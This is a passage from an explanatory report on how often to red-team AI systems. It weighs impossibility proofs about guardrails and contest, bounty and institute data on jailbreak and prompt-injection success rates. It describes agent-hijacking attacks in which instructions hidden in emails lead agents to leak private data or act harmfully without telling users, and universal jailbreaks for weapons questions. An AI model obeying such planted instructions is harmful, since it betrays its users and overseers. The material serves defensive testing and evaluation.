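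Supporters of campaigns can reply that an organisation can run another one after each major change. This is practical if major changes are rare. At deepseek-chat's pace of ten releases in nineteen months, a two-week campaign for each release would take up about a quarter of that period. For minor updates, a smaller round could rerun the stored attacks and add a few days of human testing on whatever changed. The retailer would then need someone who can tell a minor update from a major one, which is difficult when the developer discloses little.

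The reply works less well against new jailbreaks, which can appear without any update. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted access because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that users regained access on 1 July, after Anthropic dealt with the problem. New attacks therefore have to count as triggers too, and somebody has to look for them between campaigns.

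OpenAI combined the two approaches for its next model. According to *GPT-5.6*, the company tested that model's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release, with human experts and external testers among those looking for gaps, and has continued testing them during deployment.

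## Whether a fixed set of defences can hold

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that nobody can build guardrails that stop every attack. If an organisation could build such guardrails, it would need to red-team them again only when something changed. In the announcement, NIST presents the proof as a reason to abandon "one and done" security.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, extends a famous theorem of mathematical logic to the prompts that people send to AI systems. The article, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, is research rather than official guidance, so it adds nothing to the AI RMF's recommendations. According to NIST, it shows that some prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails and that an attacker only has to find it. The theorem Vassilev proves is narrower, and the claim about guardrails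 doesn't follow from it without further assumptions.

### Gödel's theorem and the shortest program

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on sets of mathematical rules whose proofs a machine could check. If such a set is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from it. Adding one of those statements as a new rule doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged set also has unprovable truths.

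Vassilev uses a version about the length of computer programs, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a million random digits usually have no pattern, so any program that prints them has to be nearly as long as the digits. Chaitin showed that a fixed set of rules can't be used to prove that any particular string of digits needs a program longer than a certain limit, which depends on the rules, even though infinitely many strings do.

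To apply this to AI, Vassilev represents guardrails as a *checker*, written C(*T*, *p*). Given a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*, the checker returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* is a proof that the checker can verify. In his example, *T* is the statement that the organisation's policy forbids a particular prompt. He applies the term "checker" to every kind of guardrail, from filters on training data to controls on what an agent may do. Real guardrails, however, rarely check proofs. A typical filter estimates how likely a message is to break the rules and blocks it if the estimate is above a set threshold.

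### The two theorems

Theorem 2 concerns an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. It states that for any checker there is a truth *T* such that C(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*, which means that the checker accepts no proof of it. The argument has five steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. Choose a length, such as a million bits. Fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs are that short, and each prints at most one prompt.
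2. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt can produce a longer one that is still forbidden. The short programs can't print them all, so infinitely many forbidden prompts have no program of a million bits or fewer.
3. Now write a search program that goes through forbidden prompts and possible proofs in order of length. If the checker ever accepts a proof that some prompt has no program of a million bits or fewer, the search prints that prompt and stops.
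4. The search program is itself short. It needs about 20 bits to store the number one million. If the rest, including the checker, takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.
5. If the search ever stopped, a program of 10,020 bits would have printed a prompt that supposedly has no program of a million bits or fewer. The checker accepts only true statements, so this can't happen, and the search runs for ever. The statement about program length is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, but the checker can't confirm it for any of them.

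Theorem 3 extends the same claim to real systems, which limit prompt length. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, but Vassilev points out that no organisation has the resources to try them all. Even if the retailer limited its customers to 200 characters from an alphabet of 30, they could send about 10^295 different messages, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

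The proof for a finite set of forbidden prompts is less secure. If some prompt in the set has no short program, the earlier argument applies. But the prompts may all have programs below the chosen length, and then the statement about program length is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in that case because the checker never accepts the statement. However, the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't confirm, so a false statement doesn't satisfy it.

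The proof also may not cover "any checker". The search program contains the checker, so a checker that stored the right answer for every prompt in a table could make the program too long for the contradiction in step 5. Nobody could build such a table in practice, but the theorem is about what is possible in principle.

### From an unprovable statement to a prompt that gets through

Vassilev infers from Theorem 2 that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't produce a forbidden prompt that the checker fails to identify. The statement it shows to be unprovable is about the shortest program that prints a prompt. A filter only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden, which doesn't require finding that program.

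Suppose the retailer forbids every message containing the word "refund". Infinitely many messages contain it, so all five steps apply, and the checker can't prove that any of those messages lacks a short program. A simple text search still blocks them all, so Theorem 2 does not rule out a guardrail that never lets a forbidden prompt through.

The proof even assumes something close to a perfect filter. Step 3 searches all the forbidden prompts up to a given length, which requires a procedure for telling forbidden prompts from permitted ones. Anyone with that procedure can use it to block the forbidden ones. Vassilev could avoid the assumption by searching all strings instead, as Chaitin did. The theorem would then hold, but the unprovable statement would still be about program length.

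Proving that some forbidden prompt always gets through would require showing that the checker can't decide whether certain prompts are forbidden. The proof would also have to require the guardrails to let ordinary requests through, because a guard that blocks everything can't be evaded. Such a guard is useless, but less extreme versions are useful. For example, the retailer could replace the assistant's text box with five buttons, such as "Where is my order?", leaving customers no way to send an adversarial prompt. More generally, a guard can refuse any prompt it can't prove acceptable, so an undecidable case leads to an unnecessary refusal instead of a jailbreak.

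A forbidden prompt that passes the filter does harm only if the rest of the system allows it. For example, a customer may get the assistant to look for a stranger's address, but the attempt will fail if the order database releases only the logged-in customer's records.

Nobody appears to have published a reply that tests Vassilev's proof. Trade coverage has mostly repeated NIST's interpretation, as in the title of Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

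### When a perfect guardrail exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long supply the condition missing from Vassilev's argument, although they don't cite him. They consider a guard that reads a model's output and either blocks or passes it. They call a guard *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, so the difficulty is in being both.

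Their main theorem assumes that the model can produce any finite string of text. An exact guard then exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can always determine correctly whether the policy forbids a given output. If such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to build such an algorithm. To check a string, the algorithm searches for a prompt that makes the model produce it, then sees whether the guard blocks the result. The search always ends because the model can produce any string.

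If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible. The mistakes needn't be jailbreaks, because a sound guard still blocks every forbidden output, but it also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

#### A policy that a program can decide

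Suppose the retailer forbids any reply containing one of 40 phrases, such as "guaranteed refund" or an internal discount code. A program can check for these phrases without error by scanning each reply once, however cleverly a customer words the request.

The guard enforces only the policy as written. "You'll definitely get your money back" doesn't contain a listed phrase, so the guard correctly passes it, although the retailer would have wanted to stop it. The retailer can add that sentence to the list, but it would be much harder to write an algorithm that blocks every reply *meaning* that a refund is certain. Red-teamers would still be useful, because they could find harmful replies that the policy doesn't forbid.

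#### A policy that no program can decide

Suppose the assistant also writes short programs, or scripts, for the retailer's staff, and the policy forbids any script that would ever issue a refund. The guard has to judge each script before anyone runs it.

For any computer program, someone could write a script that does nothing except run the program and issue a refund when it finishes. The script breaks the policy if and only if the program finishes, so an exact guard could determine whether any given program will ever finish. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it in every case. An exact guard therefore can't exist, even though the policy is clear.

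Small changes to the rule can change the answer, as Amer and colleagues' results show when applied to the retailer.

| The retailer's rule | Can a program enforce it without error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block any script that would ever issue a refund | No | The guard would have to solve the halting problem |
| Block any script that would issue a refund within its first 1,000 steps | Yes | The guard can run the script for 1,000 steps in an isolated copy of the system |
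| Stop a running script whenever it tries to issue a refund | Yes | The payment software sees each attempt and refuses it |
| Stop a running script from handing anyone another script that would ever issue a refund | No | The software would have to judge the second script before releasing it |

The third rule is the most useful in practice. It gives the retailer an exact defence against the most expensive mistake, provided that the retailer can name the harmful action and the payment software can detect and stop every attempt. Staff would then need another way to approve genuine refunds. Amer and colleagues conclude that it is better to control an agent's actions than to judge in advance the text that requests them.

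### What the result leaves open

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a model with a maximum output length, because the model has finitely many possible outputs. An exact guard therefore exists in principle, if only as an enormous list. For an undecidable policy, Amer and colleagues show that no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit. They add that this doesn't imply that the guard for any one system is unavailable or computationally demanding.

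We also can't infer anything about average error rates, because infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare in use. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any target rate above zero, some sound guard wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. The retailer could approximate such a guard by approving the 5,000 most common replies by hand and sending every other case to a member of staff. If those replies covered 99.9% of what customers needed, the guard would be unnecessarily strict in at most one in 1,000 chats, and no unapproved reply would reach a customer.

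Ordinary use is a poor guide to losses from attackers. Amer and colleagues calculate a lower limit for the expected loss per use by multiplying the share of uses that come from an adversary, the adversary's chance of success and the smallest loss from a success. If one in 1,000 chats with a retailer's chatbot comes from a fraudster, who succeeds 10% of the time and takes at least $50, the retailer loses at least half a cent per chat on average, or $5,000 over a million chats. The retailer could reduce that figure by blocking more of the fraudsters' attempts, but not by improving accuracy with honest customers.

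Amer and colleagues therefore advise against promising that a system will never produce a kind of output defined by its meaning or effect. They recommend promising a tolerated error rate instead, for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary. A red team can test, at least roughly, whether a system meets that rate, but no number of failed attacks can prove that the system will never produce such output.

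### Filters that must be fast or leave prompts alone

Other impossibility results come closer to NIST's claim by requiring the guard to remain useful, but each covers only certain defences or certain models.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on a standard assumption from cryptography and applies to filters that must accept most innocent prompts, since a filter could otherwise block everything. It uses puzzles that take a fixed amount of computation to solve, which the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't.

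Here harmful prompts do get past a guard that still serves its users. But the theorem proves only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They regard it as a warning, because weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They also conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe on their own. The retailer, which rents its model and controls little except what surrounds it, therefore has a reason to ask the developer how the model was trained to refuse.

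*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) examines software that rewrites prompts before the model sees them. The paper assumes that every prompt has a harm score and that prompts below a threshold are safe. The software must leave safe prompts unchanged and give similar prompts similar rewrites. If a series of safe prompts gets closer and closer to a prompt exactly at the threshold, the software changes none of the safe prompts, so it can't change the one at the threshold either. It therefore can't bring every prompt below the threshold.

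A prompt exactly at the threshold may not be very dangerous. To prove that some clearly unsafe prompts also survive, Bhatt and colleagues further assume that harm scores rise faster near the threshold than the rewriting can lower them. Their theorem doesn't apply to blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters or changes to the model's training. The retailer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by refusing some messages instead of rewriting them.

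In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that any rulebook for judging programs from their code must fail to approve some safe programs if it never approves an unsafe one. At least one of those safe programs is about as long as the rulebook itself. The rulebook is again too strict. Limiting how long the programs can run makes the question decidable, but a gatekeeper that is always right may need nearly the whole time limit to judge a single program. For that program, it saves almost no time compared with running the code in isolation and watching what happens.

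His simulations show why the choice of tests matters. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a gatekeeper that ran each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones whose status he could establish. He then wrote programs to defeat each of eight gatekeepers. Only the gatekeeper that used the full time limit judged them correctly, and the other seven were wrong every time. These percentages don't carry over to real AI agents, because random programs aren't a sample of what those agents write. But the contrast supports testing with adaptive attackers, because a gatekeeper can pass many random tests and still fail against someone who has studied it.

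### What the theory implies for testing

These results support the modest conclusion that guardrails which survived one red-teaming campaign come with no general guarantee of stopping every later attack, unless the policy they enforce is narrow enough for a program to check exactly. This is a sound objection to "one and done" security, even without Vassilev's theorem.

The theory doesn't favour any particular testing frequency. The theorems give no estimate of how long an attacker needs, how often new jailbreaks appear or how much risk a round of testing removes. They also apply to continuous programmes, because even if the retailer adds a rule every night, its guardrails are still a finite set each morning. NIST quotes Vassilev making the same point about Gödel's incompleteness, which returns each time someone adds a statement to deal with it. The case for repeated updates has to rest on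 evidence that they make attacks harder, including measurements of how often attacks succeed over time.

Vassilev recommends three measures, according to NIST:

- **Constant red-teaming**, to discover adversarial prompts before attackers do.
- **Continuous updates**, to harden the guardrails against each prompt that the red team discovers.
- **Operational resilience**, to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

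Vassilev doesn't specify what "constant" means in hours or days. In the article, he notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, which leaves defenders room to improve. He thinks updating the policy "may be effective" because prompts that defeated the old one may fail against the new one. He doesn't report an experiment to test this.

His goal is economic, like that of Microsoft's red team. He wants finding a new exploit to cost more than attackers can afford, even though they could always find one in theory. This is a more realistic target than perfect guardrails. Suppose a new method of getting improper refunds takes $20,000 worth of work to discover, and the retailer's daily limit on refunds stops a thief after $5,000. An attack on this retailer alone would lose money. Of the three measures, red-teaming and updates can raise the cost of discovery, while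 resilience lowers the amount a thief can take.

The calculation changes if the method also works on other companies' systems. NIST quotes Vassilev's warning that when hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits the same weakness in another's. If twenty shops rented the same model and had the same $5,000 limit, the method could bring in $100,000. The retailer's safety would then depend partly on how quickly the other shops and the developer shared what they knew about the attack. The retailer can't derive any of these amounts from a theorem, so to estimate the cost of a new exploit, it would have to let skilled people attack the assistant and record how long they took.

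## How time, repeated attempts and change affect results

Several groups have recorded how often people and programs get past an AI system's defences, and how long it takes them. Their results can help an organisation decide whether to spend extra red-teaming money on more attempts, better attackers or retesting when the system changes, though the evidence is stronger for some of these options than for others.

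### Two calculations

Suppose a particular message gets an improper refund out of the retailer's assistant 1% of the time, because the model's answers vary at random. A fraudster who sends it once will almost certainly fail. If she sends it 100 times and the tries are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, so she has a 63% chance of at least one refund. In general, an attack that works with probability *p* succeeds at least once in *n* independent tries with probability

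1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The same formula explains the rule of thumb that if *n* attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This limit is the success rate *p* at which all *n* attempts would fail only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 attacks on the assistant all fail, the retailer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

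A success rate just under 1% would still give the fraudster roughly a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. To hold her chance to 5%, the retailer would have to show that the rate is below about 0.05%. That takes nearly 6,000 test attempts, all of them unsuccessful, which is almost 60 times as many tries as the fraudster makes.

Both calculations assume that the tries are independent and have the same chance of success. Even if three thousand messages from a public list fail, the retailer learns little about whether a message would work if someone wrote it after studying its assistant for a week.

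### Repeating one attack and trying many

A January 2025 experiment by the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) shows how far the first calculation can be from actual results. The institute studied agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection that uses an email, file or web page to take over an agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces. Staff chose five tasks an attacker might want done, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

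If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, an attack would have failed 25 times in a row in less than one in a billion cases, and the share of attacks that succeeded at least once in 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. The actual share was lower, probably because some attacks worked nearly every time while others kept failing however often the staff repeated them.

The retailer can't tell from an average success rate whether repeating its attacks would make more of them succeed. Suppose it has 100 stored attacks with an average success rate of 1%. If each attack works 1% of the time, about 63 of them would succeed at least once if the retailer sent each one 100 times. If one attack always works and the other 99 never do, the retailer would learn nothing new after the first round.

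Trying *different* attacks seems to bring results closer to the formula. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan AI, a company that hosts red-teaming competitions, reports on a public contest in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, made an agent break its own policy. The organisers give an overall success rate of 12.7%, apparently because they divided by user sessions, which can each include many attempts.

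The organisers then picked 4,700 successful attacks, about 107 for each scenario, and ran them against 19 models. With one query, the models broke policy in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten queries, presumably each a different attack, the figure was close to 100% for most models. The formula gives a similar result, since at least one of ten independent tries will succeed 89% of the time if each has a 20% chance. These rates are far above what a beginner would achieve, because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

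A later contest provides the best evidence for testing longer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models over three weeks. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Even so, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for each model it stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated. The participants evidently weren't running out of attacks, and a contest half as long would have produced about half as many successes.

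Some of the steady flow of successful attacks must have come from people reusing what already worked rather than finding new flaws. One template, with small changes of wording, accounted for 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 also show that repeated attempts have limits. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it and succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each had the same 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attempts. In fact, 24 had none. Some of those may have received few attempts, but others were probably much harder, and more attempts of the same kind might never have succeeded there.

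### Attackers who adapt

Better attacks raised the success rate more than repetition did in the hijacking tests. The strongest previously known attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank, that they were not designed for.

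Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same to 12 published defences. They tuned each attack to the specific defence and used a lot of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The table shows two of their results alongside those of the hijacking test. All three come from AgentDojo, but the tasks and models differ, so the results are best compared across each row.

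| Target | Known attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an agent | 11% | 81% |
| Two defences that add instructions or markers to the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| A model trained to resist injected instructions | 2% | 96% |

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they know how a defence works, but they can succeed without knowing. Against one defence that relies on a secret, the researchers succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. The strongest of the four filters they tested still failed 71% of the time. The researchers still consider filters worth having because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers.

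These figures show that a defence can fail, but not how soon it will, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't study how much effort each attack needed. They also sometimes gave their programs information that a customer wouldn't have, such as a filter's confidence score. A fraudster with little time and equipment is a much weaker attacker. The results cast the most doubt on low attack success rates that developers get by running a fixed list of old attacks.

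Newer models show the same pattern. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian research institute AI4I, used four families of automated attack to pursue 7,826 harmful requests, and had three other models vote on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, including nearly all those that disguised the request in a fixed way. Most of the remaining failures came from attacks that changed in response to the model's answers. If developers have learned to stop the well-known attacks, tests that use only those attacks will overstate their models' safety more each year.

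Skill also varies widely between people. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. Five families of attack worked across several models and scenarios with minimal changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. A company can't easily tell in advance who will find such attacks. The retailer might therefore learn more from eight outsiders with ten hours each than from one outsider with eighty, provided ten hours is long enough to become familiar with the assistant.

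The evidence that better attackers affect results is stronger than the contests' evidence that longer testing does. In the hijacking tests, new attacks raised the success rate by 70 percentage points and 24 more tries raised it by 23 points, though the two measurements used different sets of tasks.

### Large tests that found nothing

Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, are an unusually well-documented case of a long, unsuccessful search. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme that invited 405 people to attack a prototype for up to $15,000. No participant found the universal jailbreak required to win, which had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. The researchers usually put the effort at more than 3,000 hours, and their mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval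 from 3,242 to 7,417.

Anthropic then opened a revised system to the public for a week in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own summary, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but four participants got through all eight questions in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

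The two tests were too different to support the conclusion, which people sometimes draw, that a crowd managed in a week what experts couldn't in two months. The experts attacked a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, while the public attacked a more permissive version. The public also got immediate automatic grading of whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and patched the weakness. It also announced cash prizes on the third day, so the late successes may be due as much to the money as to the extra time.

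Chance could also account for the difference. In the invited test, 183 people actively took part. If one in 339 such people can find a universal jailbreak, there is about a 58% chance that a group of 183 will include nobody who can. By the 3/*n* rule, the invited test showed only that fewer than about 1.6% of similar people would have succeeded. The public result is well within that limit.

Anthropic has since tested several more designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts a flaw as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. A universal jailbreak must get answers this detailed to all eight.

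| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version built for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, so the zero-failure calculation gives a limit of about one in 190,000. Yet expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The limit may well have been correct for the kind of attempt that participants were making, but it didn't apply to people who worked differently. Another 569,000 attempts by the same participants might not have revealed the problem.

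The last system has the lowest rate of high-risk flaws, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but the flaw counts are small. If it had been no better than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would still have found one flaw or none about 12% of the time, with an average of 3.7. The improvement is probably real, given the other changes to the design, but this test alone isn't enough to establish it.

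Cunningham and colleagues also give some idea of how long a campaign needs to be. Finding a universal jailbreak took an average of 27 hours against the previous generation, and the single success against the next design took 100 hours. The one high-risk flaw in the newest system took 30 hours to find. A tester hired for three working days would usually have run out of time before finding any of these. These figures include only the people who succeeded, so they understate how long a typical tester would need.

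### How long experts need

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long AISI experts needed to find a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the earlier system to answer a range of requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times as much effort.

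The first system would have failed a five-hour test and the second would have passed, though both could be broken. As defences improve, testers find less in a campaign of the same length, and its organisers may conclude that a system is safe when the testers only ran out of time. Organisations therefore have to lengthen their campaigns as systems get harder to break if they want the results to remain informative. Limits also affect measurements of what a model can do. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed its measured ability.

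The comparison covers only two systems and one kind of misuse, which developers defend against more heavily than almost any other. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, contrasts about five hours to break defences against biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences, and found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. A model that takes seven hours to break on biology may not protect the retailer's refund policy equally well, because the developer has probably built no special defence for refunds.

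Testers can also express the limit of a test in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. A dollar estimate is more useful than "no jailbreak found" because a reader can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain.

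A system that withstands one team's attacks can still fail against another's. According to the security firm Penligent, which summarises OpenAI's safety documentation, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the jailbreaks it was told about before release, and FAR.AI ran its tests afterwards. The fixes may explain the difference in results, or UK AISI's testers may have been better at this particular task. UK AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar methods.

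### What happens after a change

There is little evidence on how changing a system affects red-teaming results. The competitions and government tests were meant to measure how well systems resist attack, and hardly any of them changed one thing about a system and retested it with the same effort. They do provide several partial comparisons.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest. Of these, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16%, or about 430, against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The update seems to have helped, but the set included attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while nobody in the contest had attacked Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks written for the newer model might work more often. In the hijacking tests, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also much more robust than its predecessor against known attacks, but it was less robust against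 new ones that red-teamers wrote for it.

If the retailer reruns its regression tests after an update and more of them pass, the new model may be safer or the attacks may be out of date. To find out which, the retailer needs someone to develop new attacks against the new model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, based on the same contest, notes that attacks developed against robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Rerunning old attacks is therefore a good check when the retailer moves to a cheaper, weaker model, but a poor one when it moves to a stronger model.

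A single rerun can mislead. Many attacks that had succeeded in the contest failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. If a stored attack works half the time and a fix does nothing, the attack still has a 50% chance of failing once, but only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. The retailer should therefore send each stored attack several times before it marks the problem as solved.

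The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two versions of Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Of the rerun attacks, 30% succeeded against the version that reasons before it answers and 35% against the version that doesn't. The difference is modest, but a customer might see the choice between the two as only a matter of speed or cost.

The evidence on adding new tools is indirect. In the 2025 contest, attacks typed straight into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1%. The retailer becomes exposed to the second kind when it first lets the assistant read couriers' emails. In the later contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.9% of attempts when it called tools and 16.2% when it operated a computer screen, but across all the models the rate was higher for tool use (4.8%) than for screen use (3.1%). The scenarios differed as well as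 the tools, so these figures can't be used to predict the effect of adding a tool. They show that a good result in one job may not carry over to another.

New tools can also increase the harm from a successful attack, because a more capable agent can do more damage once someone has hijacked it. UK AISI found that software which outsiders built around a model after its release could improve its performance on programming tasks by almost 40% at the peak in late 2024, though this figure measures ability, not security. The institute also says that giving customers access to fine-tuning may introduce further weaknesses, but it offers no figures. An organisation that trains a rented model on its own data therefore has good reason to test it again, but can't use these studies to estimate how much less secure the model might be.

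Installation and configuration mistakes can also affect results. One participant in Anthropic's invited test appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had installed the classifier. The mistake let up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, through after the classifier had flagged an answer. A configuration problem also stopped UK AISI from verifying OpenAI's final fixes to GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports. Neither problem was in the model itself, so testers have to attack the whole system as customers will use it, after every change to the way it is installed.

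Repeated contests may provide better evidence. Dziemian and colleagues planned regular rounds because fixed tests go out of date, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. They planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, which keeps the contest relevant but makes it hard to separate the effects of better attackers, better models and harder tasks. If the organisers kept a few models and scenarios unchanged between rounds, they could measure how quickly a test result loses its value.

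## How much of the work can be automated

Skilled testers cost too much to attack a system every night, so a continuous programme relies on software for most of the attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that human testers cover only a small part of the possible prompts and that their work is hard to reproduce, while fixed benchmarks may miss failures specific to one model. An automated attacker can adapt its tests as it goes and still keep a full record. Its results depend on what its designers reward and on how well another program can recognise a failure.

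### The testing loop

Most automated systems repeat five steps, applied here to the retailer's assistant:

1. A generator, usually a language model, receives a goal, such as obtaining a stranger's address, and writes a message.
2. A copy of the assistant, connected to invented customers and orders, answers it.
3. A judge, which may be another language model or a simple check, scores the answer.
4. The system stores each success with the full conversation and the assistant's version, so that staff can fix the flaw and keep the attack as a regression test.
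5. The generator uses the scores to choose its next messages.

A generator can learn by keeping notes on past attempts. It can also learn through reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In one simple version, it writes 16 messages for the same goal, and each gets a score *r* of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then uses

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

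If four of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes messages like the successful four more likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing.

A generator therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used a more elaborate version of this method to train an attacker and a defender against each other. When both started untrained, the defender dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, so they trained the attacker alone first. They also found that removing a model's refusals doesn't make it a skilled attacker. In a test against GPT-4.1, the uncensored models they tried achieved at most 55% of the harmful goals, while their best trained attacker achieved about 90%.

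### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing loop that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The loop tests agent hijacking by hiding an attacker's instructions in an email or calendar entry. In the published tests, the attacker tried to make the model send out a passport number, social security number or password-reset token from earlier in the conversation.

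The researchers invented 2,000 conversations for each scenario and held some back, so that a hidden instruction had to work in conversations the attacker had never seen. An attack succeeded only if the model called the right tool and included the private data in the call, which a program can check exactly.

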